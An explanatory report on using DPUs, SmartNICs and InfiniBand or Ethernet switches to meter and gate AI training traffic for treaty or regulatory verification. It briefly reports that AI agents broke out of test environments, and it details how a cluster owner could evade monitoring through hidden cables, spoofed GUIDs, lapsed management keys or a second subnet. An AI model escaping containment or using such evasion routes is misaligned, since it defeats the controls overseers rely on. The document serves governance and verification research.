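# DPUs and SmartNICs as enforcement points on AI cluster traffic

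## Network cards with their own processors, and the AI clusters they serve

A network interface card (NIC) connects a server to a network by turning data in the server's memory into signals on a cable and turning arriving signals back into data. For a long time it did little else. Over the past decade or so, cloud companies have fitted their servers with cards that have their own processors, memory and operating system, and have moved much of the work of running the network onto these cards. The most capable are called data processing units (DPUs). SmartNIC is a looser term for any programmable network card.

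Cloud companies' first motive for using these cards was financial, because moving networking, storage and security tasks onto them frees server processors to rent out. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of up to 30% for the share of a data centre's processing capacity that these tasks take up. A second benefit is that customers who rent a server cannot reach the software on its card, and some AI governance proposals build on this. A large AI model trains on thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and much of that data passes through network cards. A card could in principle count the traffic, block some of it, and give an outsider evidence about which machines belong to the cluster. Whether it could do so in practice depends on where in the server the card sits and who controls it.

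### From network card to DPU

An ordinary network card is built around a fixed-function chip. To send data, the chip takes a block that the host (the server's main processor and operating system) has prepared, wraps it in a frame and transmits it. When a frame arrives, the chip passes it to the host over PCIe, the bus that connects a server's internal devices. The host does everything else. A second generation, the offload card, added circuits for specific tasks, such as computing checksums or managing TCP connections, but buyers cannot program new functions. A SmartNIC lets developers define which packet headers the card recognises and what happens to each packet.

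Kfoury and colleagues acknowledge that "SmartNIC" has no agreed definition, and use the word for the whole latest generation of cards, including DPUs. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) instead treats a SmartNIC as part of the server and a DPU as a small computer on the network, with its own processor, memory and storage. Intel calls its DPUs infrastructure processing units, or IPUs. NVIDIA also sells a SuperNIC, a card tuned for traffic between GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI), with less room for independent software. The useful distinction for governance is whether a card has its own operating system, because only a card that does can run someone else's monitoring software without the host's cooperation.

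### One packet's route through the card

A packet reaches the card's port as electrical or optical pulses. The port circuitry recovers the bits and checks them for errors, and a parser picks out the headers, which give the source and destination addresses, the protocol, and perhaps the label of a customer's virtual network. The headers then go through a series of match-action tables, which pair patterns with instructions. A packet from machine A to machine B might match a row with instructions to add one to a counter and forward the packet to the host, while a packet from machine C might match a row with an instruction to drop it. Other circuits can decrypt the packet, or delay it to keep a customer within a speed limit. Chips and Cheese's *Intel’s E2200 “Mount Morgan” IPU at Hot Chips 2025* explains that Intel's newest IPU can accept a packet every clock cycle and can run a packet through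 its tables twice, once for the outer headers and once for a second packet wrapped inside.

Most packets never reach the card's general-purpose cores, which are usually Arm cores. In off-path designs such as BlueField, an embedded switch follows the rules in its tables to send each packet either to the host or to the cores. Commonly, only the first packet of a new connection goes to the cores, where software looks up the policy and writes a row into the hardware table. The hardware then handles the rest of the connection without the cores.

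The reason is that a card has very little time to process each packet. Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCENIC*, a paper on an open-source SmartNIC, that at 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) a card has about 167 nanoseconds for each full-size packet. In their view, this effectively rules out running a per-packet algorithm on an embedded processor. Some cards do put their cores directly in the traffic stream, which is called an on-path design, but giving those cores too much work slows all of the server's traffic.

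In the last step, a direct memory access engine copies the data over PCIe into the host's memory or, on cards that support it, straight into a GPU's memory. This engine is a circuit that reads and writes memory without the main processor's help.

### Who writes the rules

The data plane is the tables and circuits that move packets, and the control plane is the software that fills those tables with rules. On an ordinary server, the control plane runs on the host, so anyone with administrator rights there can rewrite the rules. This is a problem for cloud companies that rent out whole physical servers ("bare metal"), because the customer has those rights.

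A card's control plane is isolated from the host when the card accepts rules only from its own cores, which receive instructions through a separate management port. The customer can wipe the server and install any operating system, but cannot change or read the rules. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* treats this isolation as an extra layer of security against "nefarious tenants", which is what the industry designed it for. It gives no protection against anyone who controls the management port and its passwords, which in a data centre means the operator.

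### Four product families

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for BlueField-4, its current DPU, lists 800 Gb/s of throughput (twice that of BlueField-3), 64 Arm cores and up to 128 GB of memory. The card is part of the Vera Rubin platform. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the platform's 72-GPU rack system entered full production in August. More conventional servers with the card should follow in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026).

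Intel presented its second-generation IPU, the E2200, in 2025. According to the company's own slides, *Intel IPU E2200* (Fleming, Chang and colleagues, 2025), it runs at 400 Gb/s, up from 200 Gb/s for its predecessor, and has up to 24 Arm cores and a separate management processor that handles secure start-up. Intel also develops custom IPUs with Google, and the two companies announced in April 2026 that they would expand that work.

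AMD's Pensando line divides network traffic between two cards. The third-generation Salina DPU, at 400 Gb/s, handles a server's traffic with users and storage, while the Vulcano AI NIC, at 800 Gb/s, carries traffic between racks of GPUs. AMD's product brief also describes installing Salina as a "bump in the wire" between the switch and an ordinary network card, an unusual arrangement in which the DPU draws only power from the server and needs no software on the host.

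Nitro is Amazon's in-house family of these cards. Amazon Web Services (AWS) fits them in its own data centres and bases its promises to keep customers' machines private on them. The sixth generation gives a single rented machine up to 600 Gb/s, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 M8in and M8ib instances* (2026). AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented a seventh on 1 December 2026, as reported in Haranas's *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026).

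### The networks of an AI cluster

A server in an AI cluster sits on several networks at once, and a card on one of them may carry no traffic from the others. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta, with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, that show the basic layout. Each server has eight GPUs joined by a very fast internal switch. That switch and its links are the scale-up network. A front-end Ethernet network carries job scheduling, ordinary connections and storage traffic, with training data coming in and checkpoints (saved copies of a half-trained model) going out. A separate back-end network, the scale-out network, joins the servers to each other. Meta built it with InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing. Two servers share a rack, ten racks form a pod, and traffic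 between pods passes through a further layer of switches.

Engineers also sort traffic by direction. North-south traffic runs between the data centre and the outside world, and east-west traffic runs between machines inside it. Storage traffic does not fit neatly into either category, because it stays inside the data centre but usually shares the front-end network with the north-south traffic.

Training traffic is mostly east-west. At each step, a model processes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. When many servers train one model, groups of them usually work on different examples and compute different gradients, which they must combine before the next step. The software uses the fastest links available, so it combines gradients over the scale-up links first where it can, and then across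 the scale-out network.

A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, produces 200 gigabytes of gradients per step. A single 400 Gb/s link would need four seconds to carry them once, so clusters spread the load over many links. Some ways of splitting a model need even more exchange. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of the same layer and continuously swap intermediate results, so engineers try to keep this traffic on the scale-up network.

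Scale-up networks have grown from a single server to a whole rack. In AMD's Helios system, 72 GPUs work as one unit. Each GPU can send 14.4 terabits (1.8 terabytes) per second over scale-up links, six times the 2.4 terabits per second it can send over scale-out links, according to figures ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference. The scale-up links run from GPU to switch without passing through a network card, so a training job that fits inside one rack need not send any gradients through a DPU or a SuperNIC. However, AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) notes that a single rack is rarely large enough for AI at full scale, and that gradients then have to move over the scale-out network.

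Cloud companies have usually used BlueField DPUs on the north-south side of AI clusters and SuperNICs on the east-west side, with the SuperNICs taking their settings from the host. In early 2026, NVIDIA announced a change to this called BlueField Astra. Each SuperNIC in a Vera Rubin server now has a direct connection to the BlueField-4, which programs and monitors it without going through the host. For the first time, in NVIDIA's words, "the DPU controls all network I/O to and from the compute node".

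The DPU described in that sentence holds only the control plane. The gradients still flow through the SuperNICs, which enforce the rules in their own hardware. The claim does not extend to the scale-up links, and according to the datasheet, Astra is available only on "select" Rubin platforms. Still, this is the most relevant hardware change so far for governing training traffic from a card, because it takes control of east-west traffic away from whoever runs the host.

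### RDMA, or how gradients avoid the operating system

In conventional networking, the card places arriving packets in the host's memory, and the operating system puts them in order, requests missing ones, and copies the data to the receiving program. Each step takes processor time, and link speeds have kept rising while processor speeds have levelled off.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards move data between two machines' memory without either operating system handling it. The operating system still helps with setup, when a program registers a region of memory with the card and the two machines exchange addresses and access keys. After that, the program places requests in a queue that the card reads directly. For a write request, the first card fetches the data and sends it, and the second card checks the key and writes the data to the requested address. If the memory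 belongs to a GPU, gradients can go from one GPU through two cards to another GPU without being stored in either host's main memory. InfiniBand has RDMA built in, and a protocol called RoCE brings it to Ethernet.

A firewall or traffic log in the host's operating system therefore misses the traffic that matters most in training. The card and the switch are the obvious remaining places to monitor it. A counter on the card can also miss traffic, depending on which circuits the traffic goes through. Chips and Cheese reports that the RDMA block in Intel's E2200 can bypass the packet-processing pipeline to save time, so a counter that existed only in the pipeline's tables would miss the traffic that bypassed it. Intel's slides list detailed telemetry and statistics for each flow within the RDMA block itself, which a monitoring scheme for that card would have to read.

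### Metering, gating and attestation

Metering means counting traffic by source, destination and volume, which requires no access to the contents. Gating means blocking or slowing traffic that a policy does not allow. Cards on sale today can do both in some form, since cloud companies bill customers for traffic and cap their speeds. AMD's brief for Salina lists metering, rate control and access lists as ordinary features. A faulty meter leaves an unreliable record, while a faulty gate can halt a training run that cost its owner millions of dollars or allow a run that it should have stopped.

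An attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. It relies on a root of trust, a piece of hardware with a built-in key. As the card starts up, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its firmware. It signs the hash with a key derived from the root of trust. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of an approved version. BlueField-4 supports this through SPDM, an industry standard for the exchange. A valid attestation shows that a genuine card is running known firmware, but it doesn't show whether the server has a second, undisclosed card.

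The owner of a cluster buys, installs and runs it, and has physical access to the machines. A tenant rents machines from the owner without physical access to them. A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, that wants proof of how the cluster is used. The industry built its cards to protect owners from tenants, and tenants from each other. But a verifier has to guard against the owner, who chose the cards, holds the management passwords and can move the cables. When an AI company trains models in its own data centre, it is both owner and tenant, so separating the control plane from the host does very little for the verifier.

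If two states agree to cap the size of training runs, or a regulator requires a licence above some amount of computation, a verifier has to find out whether a data centre is training one very large model or running thousands of small jobs. Chip counts and electricity bills can't distinguish the two. Network traffic might, because servers training one model together must exchange large volumes of data at regular intervals, and a record of which machines sent how much to which others reveals less than the code or the model would. The traffic can still be ambiguous, because AMD lists distributed inference, in which a model spread over many machines answers users' requests, among the loads that data centres now run alongside training. The verifier would have to learn to tell inference from training, or else keep traffic between groups of machines so low that large-scale training is impractical,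 whatever the owner says the machines are for.

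## The case for letting the cards meter and gate training traffic

A verifier that wants to distinguish training from inference, or to limit traffic between groups of machines, needs a checkpoint that handles all of a server's network traffic and that the server's software cannot switch off. Network cards already come close to this. All traffic between servers on the scale-out network goes through a card, and on a DPU the host cannot change the rules for that traffic.

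Security engineers call a checkpoint like this a reference monitor. It has to check every request, resist tampering by the software it controls, and be simple enough for experts to examine properly. *SADRA* (2026), a paper on access control in data centres whose servers share pools of memory and devices, credits SmartNICs with the first two properties. Its tamper resistance assumes an attacker who controls the host's software, and doesn't cover one who can open the server. On simplicity, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), one of the few governance works to consider network cards specifically, notes that a card's architecture is typically simpler than a server processor's, which can leave attackers less to exploit. It also describes the cards as well placed to observe workloads spread over many AI chips, because they sit on the main data path between servers.

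Cards are also easy to update. With NVIDIA's *DOCA Flow*, a library for programming the packet-handling hardware on its cards, engineers can start a standby copy of a program, let it take over the traffic, and replace the original without losing any packets. A regulator could change a rule during a training run without stopping it. The regulator could also update the rules as companies change how they train models, which isn't possible with limits built permanently into a chip.

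Finally, data centres already buy these cards as security devices. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, notes that the large security companies Palo Alto, Check Point and Fortinet have products that run on NVIDIA's platforms. Governance would be a new use for the cards, but an owner who has installed such a product has already accepted that a card may block a server's traffic.

### What the cards enforce today

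The clearest example is BlueField-3's zero-trust mode, in which the card treats its own server as a possible attacker. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes two servers connected through one switch, each with a single BlueField-3 as its only interface for workload traffic. The BlueField-3 looks like an ordinary network card to the host, but all workload traffic passes through routing software and hardware on it. The guide includes tests with both RDMA and conventional traffic. The setup is much smaller than a training cluster, but the tests show that a card can sit between an untrusted host and the network while RDMA keeps working.

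Cisco runs a firewall on the same family of cards. It tracks open connections, applies rules to each one at 400 Gb/s, and records individual flows in hardware. Cisco planned general availability for the last quarter of 2026. The firewall protects the front-end network, which Cisco calls "the real security domain" because users, storage systems and outside traffic all meet there. That priority makes sense for keeping intruders out, but gradients mostly travel over the back-end network, which the firewall does not cover.

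NVIDIA's newest security product is a platform for containing AI agents, launched in September 2026 after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. NVIDIA's launch post (2026) lists verifiable policy and out-of-band enforcement among the platform's principles, meaning that the controls should run on a separate device that the agent cannot reach. The platform's Sentry component does this from a BlueField-4 card. According to a later NVIDIA post (2026), the card sits on the server's only path to the AI model that drives the agent. A program on the card terminates the agent's encrypted connection, reads each request, checks it against written rules, and passes it on or refuses it. Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds and keeps tamper-evident records.

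Sentry already has several pieces of a governance scheme: a policy, a checkpoint outside the host, and a record that is hard to alter unnoticed. But it has to read the contents of the requests it inspects, which agents send to models and which are small compared with the gradients of a large training run. A verifier who only wants to know how much data went where needs less information about each transfer, but has to monitor far more traffic.

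### How BlueField-4 manages the east-west cards

In August 2026 NVIDIA also introduced Scale-In, its name for the network that carries essentially north-south traffic, connecting servers to users, storage and services. A compute tray in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 7.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth. BlueField-4's own port supplies 0.8 terabits of that, and the east-west paths through ConnectX-9 SuperNICs supply the other 6.4, nearly 90%. A BlueField-4 that governed only its own port would miss most of the tray's capacity, including the part built for training.

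Astra, which lets the DPU program the SuperNICs directly, is meant to cover the rest. NVIDIA says the operator sends a policy to the DPU's out-of-band port, and software on the DPU's Arm cores, including a version of the virtual switch Open vSwitch, turns it into rules for the SuperNICs to enforce. According to NVIDIA's Scale-In post, BlueField-4 also monitors telemetry (measurements of traffic and of the devices' condition) and updates the policies in response. BlueField-4 can also start the server and load its operating system over the network, so the rules are in place before a tenant's first program runs. This removes a gap at start-up when a meter might otherwise miss traffic.

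This division of labour saves power. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's estimate that giving every network card its own processor, memory and management connection would take four times as much power. At the same conference, NVIDIA demonstrated a BlueField-4 in a running Vera Rubin system that could see all the ConnectX-9 cards and the traffic crossing them. NVIDIA's posts on Astra do not specify whether the telemetry includes a byte count for each remote machine. A metering scheme would need that count, so checking for it would be one of the first tests to run.

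Astra's reach also depends on the type of network. NVIDIA describes it in terms of Ethernet. WWT, which resells and installs this equipment, explains that in InfiniBand clusters the training traffic goes through the ConnectX-9 cards without passing through BlueField-4. The DPU can still collect some information about that traffic by reading the operating system's records in the host's memory. These records are weaker evidence for a verifier than a count in the card's hardware, because an owner who controls the operating system may be able to falsify them.

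### What governance researchers have asked for

Governance researchers have been clearer about wanting limits on cluster traffic than about which device should apply them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Five include restrictions on bandwidth or latency, four include verification by equipment outside the AI chip, and seven include on-site inspectors.

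Regulation offers some precedent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recounts that a 2023 US executive order set reporting requirements for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking of more than 100 Gb/s. The order relied on companies to report their own figures, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari counts network bandwidth among the data that cloud companies already collect for billing and fraud detection, and rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. In cooperative settings, classifiers that combine network bandwidth with signals such as power use have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the workload.

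*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of cluster membership. It grew out of a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The paper's goal, verifiable cluster configuration, is reliable evidence of which AI chips took part in a training run. Without that evidence, an owner could report accurate figures for half of the chips and leave out the rest.

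O'Gara and colleagues consider two ways to go further and limit a cluster's size. In a fixed set, the manufacturer joins a group of chips into a pod with fast internal links and very slow links to anything outside. In an adjustable cap, each chip uses cryptographic identities to check which chips it is connecting to, and accepts only a certain number of them. A regulator or another trusted body can raise or lower that number. The fixed set is simpler, but AI chips in large clusters fail often enough to need regular replacement, which is difficult when a pod rejects chips from outside the original set.

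*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a speed target to the pod idea. Links between pods should be fast enough to carry users' questions and a model's answers, but slow enough that a large training run would take, for example, 100 times longer. The cabling itself would limit the speed, with random inspections and cameras to catch anyone who changes it.

O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether switches, cluster management software or the AI chips themselves should enforce an electronic limit. Management software has the best overview of the cluster but may be easy to tamper with. Network cards and switches are harder for the host to reach, but each receives information only about the devices it connects to directly. To get around this tradeoff, they suggest encrypting everything that leaves an AI chip and controlling who receives the keys, because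 a chip without the right key can't use the data. They also leave open how to restrict network equipment without disrupting customers who aren't training AI.

No published work appears to contain a full design for governance through DPUs, so the scheme below is a reconstruction. It applies the adjustable cap to network cards, using functions that NVIDIA documents for its own products.

### A reconstructed scheme, step by step

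The scheme starts with a signed policy file, which lists the cards in the cluster, the machines each card may exchange data with (its permitted peers), the amount of data allowed between each pair, and an expiry date. The file also has a version number so that nobody can reload an older, looser policy. Each card checks the signature before it accepts the file. People disagree about who should hold the signing key, so that question needs separate treatment.

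Software on the card then turns the list of peers into rows in the hardware tables. NVIDIA documents all the necessary actions in DOCA Flow, including counting, rate limits and dropping. This works for RDMA traffic on Ethernet because the current version of RoCE wraps its messages in ordinary internet packets. The documented list of headers contains no InfiniBand addresses, so an InfiniBand cluster would need another method. By default, the hardware sends a packet that matches no row to ordinary software, so the governance program needs a final rule that drops it.

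An address doesn't reliably identify a machine, since the owner assigns the addresses and could give a permitted one to an undisclosed server. The remedy is for each card to encrypt its traffic with keys that only the cards of permitted peers hold. O'Gara and colleagues propose doing this on the AI chip. DOCA Flow supports encryption in the card's hardware, and Astra can coordinate keys across the north-south and east-west networks. However, moving the encryption from the chip to the card leaves the data readable between the two, where an owner with physical access could attach a second card.

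Each card keeps two counters per peer, one for bytes sent and one for bytes received. In a cluster of 10,000 servers, that means about 20,000 counters per server, though a policy could save space by treating whole groups as one peer. The counts can be checked against each other, because the bytes machine A's card records as sent to machine B should roughly match the bytes B's card records as received from A, after allowing for lost and repeated packets. An owner would therefore have to alter the cards at both ends to hide a transfer.

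Enforcing the budget takes two mechanisms, because the budget is a total and the hardware limits rates. Software on the card reads the counters at intervals and compares them with the allowance, but traffic can exceed the allowance between readings. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 50 gigabytes in one second, so with one check per second, traffic could run up to 50 gigabytes over before the software detects it. A hardware rate limit keeps this overshoot small.

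Once a pair has used up its budget, the card replaces the row with one that drops the pair's packets or limits them to a very low rate. Slowing traffic is gentler in principle, but a strict limit could break connections much as a block would, because the hardware enforces the limit by dropping excess packets and RDMA handles packet loss poorly. NVIDIA lets programmers change how its cards respond to congestion, which might allow a card to signal senders to slow down before it has to drop packets.

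At the end of each period, the card signs a report containing its counters, a hash of the policy in force, the time and a serial number. A gap in the serial numbers would reveal a missing report. The signature is only as trustworthy as the attestation that a genuine card with approved firmware made it. A collector outside the cluster then combines the reports into a table of how much traffic each machine sent to every other. If every card reports, this largely resolves the concern that each card covers too little of the traffic.

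### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers here are invented. A data centre has eight servers in two groups, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, each with one 400 Gb/s card on the scale-out network. The owner has agreed to train only models that fit within one group. The policy has three rules:

| Traffic from any server | What its card does |
|---|---|
| To the other servers in its group | Forward and count, with no budget |
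| To its counterpart in the other group (A1 and B1, A2 and B2, and so on) | Forward and count, up to 8 Gb/s and 20 gigabytes per hour in each direction |
| To any other machine | Drop |

The owner breaks the agreement and trains a model with 10 billion parameters on all eight servers. At two bytes per number, a full gradient is 20 gigabytes. The software first combines gradients within each group, leaving each server with a quarter of its group's result, or 5 gigabytes. Each server then swaps its quarter with its counterpart in the other group and adds the two. The servers in each group then share the completed quarters among themselves. Every training step therefore sends 5 gigabytes in each direction between each pair of counterparts.

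Suppose each step takes ten seconds, so the run normally completes 360 steps per hour. At the 8 Gb/s ceiling, which is one gigabyte per second, the swap takes five seconds and fits within the step, so the ceiling alone barely affects the run. The hourly budget slows it far more, because each pair uses up its 20 gigabytes after four steps, or 40 seconds. The cards check once a second, so at most one more gigabyte gets through before they block the pair. The fifth step can't finish, and all eight servers wait for the next hour. The run completes four steps per hour instead of 360, which makes it 90 times slower, close to the hundredfold target in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

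The reports would also expose the owner, because four pairs that use their whole budget every hour look odd in a cluster that is supposed to run two separate jobs. If the cards reported every few seconds, the verifier would see equal bursts ten seconds apart, a typical sign of training. But more frequent reports would reveal more about the owner's legitimate work.

The same rules can catch innocent behaviour. If the owner trains a permitted model in group A and copies it to B1 to answer users' requests, the copy takes 20 gigabytes and uses up that pair's budget for the hour. The verifier could grant exceptions, or let such copies go through storage on the front-end network. But gradients could take that route too, so the cards would need to count traffic there as well. Astra would help with this because it lets one policy cover both networks.

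The owner could avoid most of the 90-fold slowdown. One hidden 400 Gb/s cable between the groups, attached to cards that the policy doesn't list, could carry the whole 20-gigabyte gradient in 0.4 seconds. Each group would need a little more time to gather and redistribute the data, but the run would continue at nearly full speed. O'Gara and colleagues call this a bridge, where a few compromised devices can smuggle averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The owner could also stay within the budget without adding a cable by having the groups exchange updates once every 90 steps, if the model still learned well enough that way.

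### What vendors promise and what a verifier needs

The example differs most from existing products in what counts as a violation. A firewall checks for connections the owner has not authorised. In a secret training run, the owner has authorised every connection, and the owner's zero-trust policy would list all eight servers as permitted peers. The hardware could enforce a policy that blocks these connections as well as one that permits them, so the result depends on who writes the policy.

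NVIDIA makes its promises to operators. It assures cloud providers that tenants "cannot bypass or alter policies" and offers regulated industries clearer audit trails. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia’s scale-in play*, also presents the product as a way for operators to control what AI agents can access and do. In NVIDIA's zero-trust guide, administrators set one root password for the management controllers of all the cards they run. If a verifier used these cards as meters, the inspected party would therefore control every meter.

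Sentry's claim to control the "only path" raises a similar problem. The path is the only one because the operator wired the server that way. An operator worried about a rogue agent has good reason to keep it that way, but an owner who wants to hide a training run has a reason to add another path, and no card can rule out a cable it isn't connected to. A verifier would still need to inspect the cabling, which most of the treaty proposals already include in some form.

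The cards' promised features best fit a regulator's needs when a cloud company owns the cluster and an AI developer rents it. If a regulator limits the developer's training runs and the cloud company cooperates, the developer is the kind of untrusted tenant that the industry designed these cards to contain. The cloud company could use much of its existing equipment to load the policy and send the reports, and it would have little to gain from helping a customer cheat, unless the customer were large enough to be worth the risk. If a developer trains in its own data centre, the scheme would also need sealed hardware, outside control of the signing keys, and people on site to check the cables.

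## The case for control in switches and subnet managers

The main argument for moving enforcement from the cards to the network's switches is that there are fewer switches, and it is easier to seal the hardware and control the keys of a hundred devices than of thousands. A switch sends each packet it receives out of the port that leads towards the packet's destination. Racks on a scale-out network normally have no direct cables between them, so every packet from one rack to another crosses at least one switch.

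A cluster of 256 servers with eight GPUs each and one network card per GPU has 2,048 cards. In a common layout with 64-port switches, 64 "leaf" switches each connect to 32 cards and use their other 32 ports for links to a second layer of 32 "spine" switches. A verifier would only have to monitor the 64 leaf switches instead of the 2,048 cards, because every card connects to one of them. Monitoring only the spine switches would miss traffic between servers on the same leaf. If one DPU per server manages all of that server's cards, as in NVIDIA's Astra, the verifier would have to monitor 256 DPUs, which is still four times the number of leaf switches.

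A switch is also a separate machine. It shares no memory or internal bus with the servers, so malicious software on a server can attack it only through the network.

### How a subnet manager sets up an InfiniBand network

InfiniBand is well suited to central control because its cards and switches can't carry ordinary traffic until a program called the subnet manager has configured them. According to Red Hat's *Configuring an InfiniBand subnet manager*, even two machines joined by a single cable need a subnet manager. NVIDIA's security guide describes what the manager does.

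The subnet manager first discovers the devices on the subnet. It sends management packets that carry a list of ports to pass through, because no device has an address yet. Each device replies with its type and its GUID, a 64-bit identifier stored in its flash memory. The manager uses the replies to build a map of the subnet, meaning all the devices it can reach and the links between them.

The manager then assigns every device a local address, works out paths, and writes a forwarding table into each switch that gives the exit port for each address. A packet from server A to server B might leave the first leaf switch by port 40, the spine by port 2 and the second leaf by port 7. If the manager leaves B's address out of the tables, the switches drop packets meant for B, which is already a crude form of gating.

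Partition keys allow more precise control. A partition is a group of machines that may communicate, and every data packet carries a 16-bit key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and one marks the sender as a full or limited member. Full members can exchange packets with anyone in the partition, but limited members can do so only with full members. The manager writes the permitted keys into each card and, if the administrator enables it, into the adjacent switch port. Software on a server can choose among the keys in its card's table but cannot add one, and the hardware discards any packet whose key doesn't match.

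In the earlier example of eight servers, the subnet manager could stop the two groups from exchanging gradients over this network by putting A1 to A4 in one partition and B1 to B4 in another. Partitions alone could not enforce the limit of 20 gigabytes per hour between counterparts, because a partition key can only allow or block traffic. The verifier's software would have to read traffic counters elsewhere and have the manager remove a server from a partition once that server had used up its allowance.

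The management key protects all these settings. Once the subnet manager sets a key on a device, the device rejects any change sent without it. Oracle, which rents InfiniBand clusters to customers who fully control their servers, gives every card and switch a different key and replaces the keys daily.

These keys work like passwords. NVIDIA's guide calls them access tokens and says they play no part in cryptographic operations, although a more recent NVIDIA post describes tenants on a shared network as "cryptographically and logically separated". Anyone who can read a management packet on the wire can copy the key inside it. This matters little to a cloud company whose tenants can't touch the cables, but a cluster's owner can touch them.

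The key can also lapse. A device that receives a wrong key alerts the manager and waits for a set period. If no answer comes, it drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. An owner could therefore unplug a verifier's manager, send a wrong key and wait for the protection to drop. An administrator can make the period infinite, but that makes it harder to recover from an ordinary manager failure.

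After setup, the subnet manager periodically rescans the network for changes. It can compare the results with a static topology file, which lists the device that should be at the far end of every link. Oracle adopted this file because a customer with full control of a server can change its card's GUID to impersonate another machine. The company records the GUIDs while testing racks at the factory, and its manager disables any link that doesn't match the file. Under a treaty, the owner could declare such a file, inspectors could check it against the cables once, and the manager could report every later change. This would give the verifier a live list of the machines on the network. The list would be weak evidence, however, because the owner could copy a listed machine's GUID to a different machine and plug that machine into the same port.

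### Who runs the manager

The cluster's owner runs the subnet manager, or the cloud company does if it is a separate firm. NVIDIA sells a management product that includes a subnet manager, and most InfiniBand switches have one built in. OpenSM is an open-source version. SUSE's *Configuring a Subnet Manager* (2026) estimates that setting it up takes less than 30 minutes and requires basic knowledge of Linux.

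Because OpenSM is open source, the two sides could examine its code, agree on a version, and run it on a machine that inspectors have sealed. But the owner can use the same code without restrictions. The manual, OpenIB's *OPENSM(8)*, lists a setting that applies partition checks at the switches to traffic in both directions, in one direction, or not at all. A governance scheme that depended on NVIDIA refusing to supply an unrestricted manager would fail because the owner could run OpenSM instead.

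An owner could leave the official manager in place and build a second subnet from spare cards, a few extra switches and a copy of OpenSM. The official manager would never discover it, because discovery follows cables and no cable would connect the two subnets. Red Hat warns that OpenSM has limited features and no active upstream development, so it may suit a large modern cluster poorly, but it would have far less to do on a small hidden link between two groups of servers.

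### What Ethernet switches offer

Ethernet has no single equivalent of the subnet manager. Each switch has its own settings, and the switches usually find routes by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Large operators add their own software to configure all the switches from one place. On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, for example, a server cannot access the training network until it authenticates through the 802.1X standard. The switch port then receives the settings for the cluster Oracle has assigned that server to. This gives much the same result as a partition, but a verifier would have to audit Oracle's own control software, and different software at other companies.

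Switches have three features that a verifier could use. The simplest is a set of counters on every port that record the bytes and packets sent in each direction. InfiniBand switches have these too, and NVIDIA's guide describes a separate key that can restrict who resets them. A port counter would show that a server sent 20 gigabytes, but not where the data went.

Access lists can supply some of that detail. An access list is an ordered set of rules that permit or drop packets based on source, destination, protocol and similar fields. Many switches can also count the packets that match each rule. Since RDMA over Ethernet uses a fixed port number, a rule can block it between two groups of addresses without affecting other traffic. But the fast memory that holds these rules often has room for only thousands of them. In the cluster above, the 32 cards on one leaf switch could each send to 2,047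 others, which makes about 65,500 pairs. The switch could easily count traffic between a few dozen groups, but probably not between every pair of cards. Each card would need to track only its own 2,047 peers.

Sampling fills part of this gap. The switch copies the headers of, say, one packet in 10,000 and sends them to a collector. A 20-gigabyte transfer in 4-kilobyte packets would produce about 490 samples. If the sampling is random, that is usually enough to estimate the transfer's size to within roughly 5%. This is accurate enough to notice a training run but too rough to enforce a tight budget on small transfers.

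All of these depend on the switch's settings and firmware, which the owner administers. Moving enforcement from the card to the switch reduces the number of devices to secure, but the owner still controls them.

### Pods with a two-speed link

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, avoids most of this problem by making the bandwidth limit between pods physical. Each pod would have about 128 chips, and its link to everything outside would pass through equipment with a two-position hardware selector, for either about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) or a standard speed such as 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and cameras could see the selector's position without learning anything about the model, its code or its data.

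A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up roughly one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending that much data out of the pod takes about 93 days at 1 Mb/s and 20 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

The lower speed comes from comparing gradients with text. Scher and Thiergart use the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024. Its gradients take up about 810 gigabytes, and they estimate that a pod of 128 H100 chips would finish a batch every 6.2 seconds. Ordinary training would therefore need about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A pod that only answered users' questions would take in about 40,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, so training would need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

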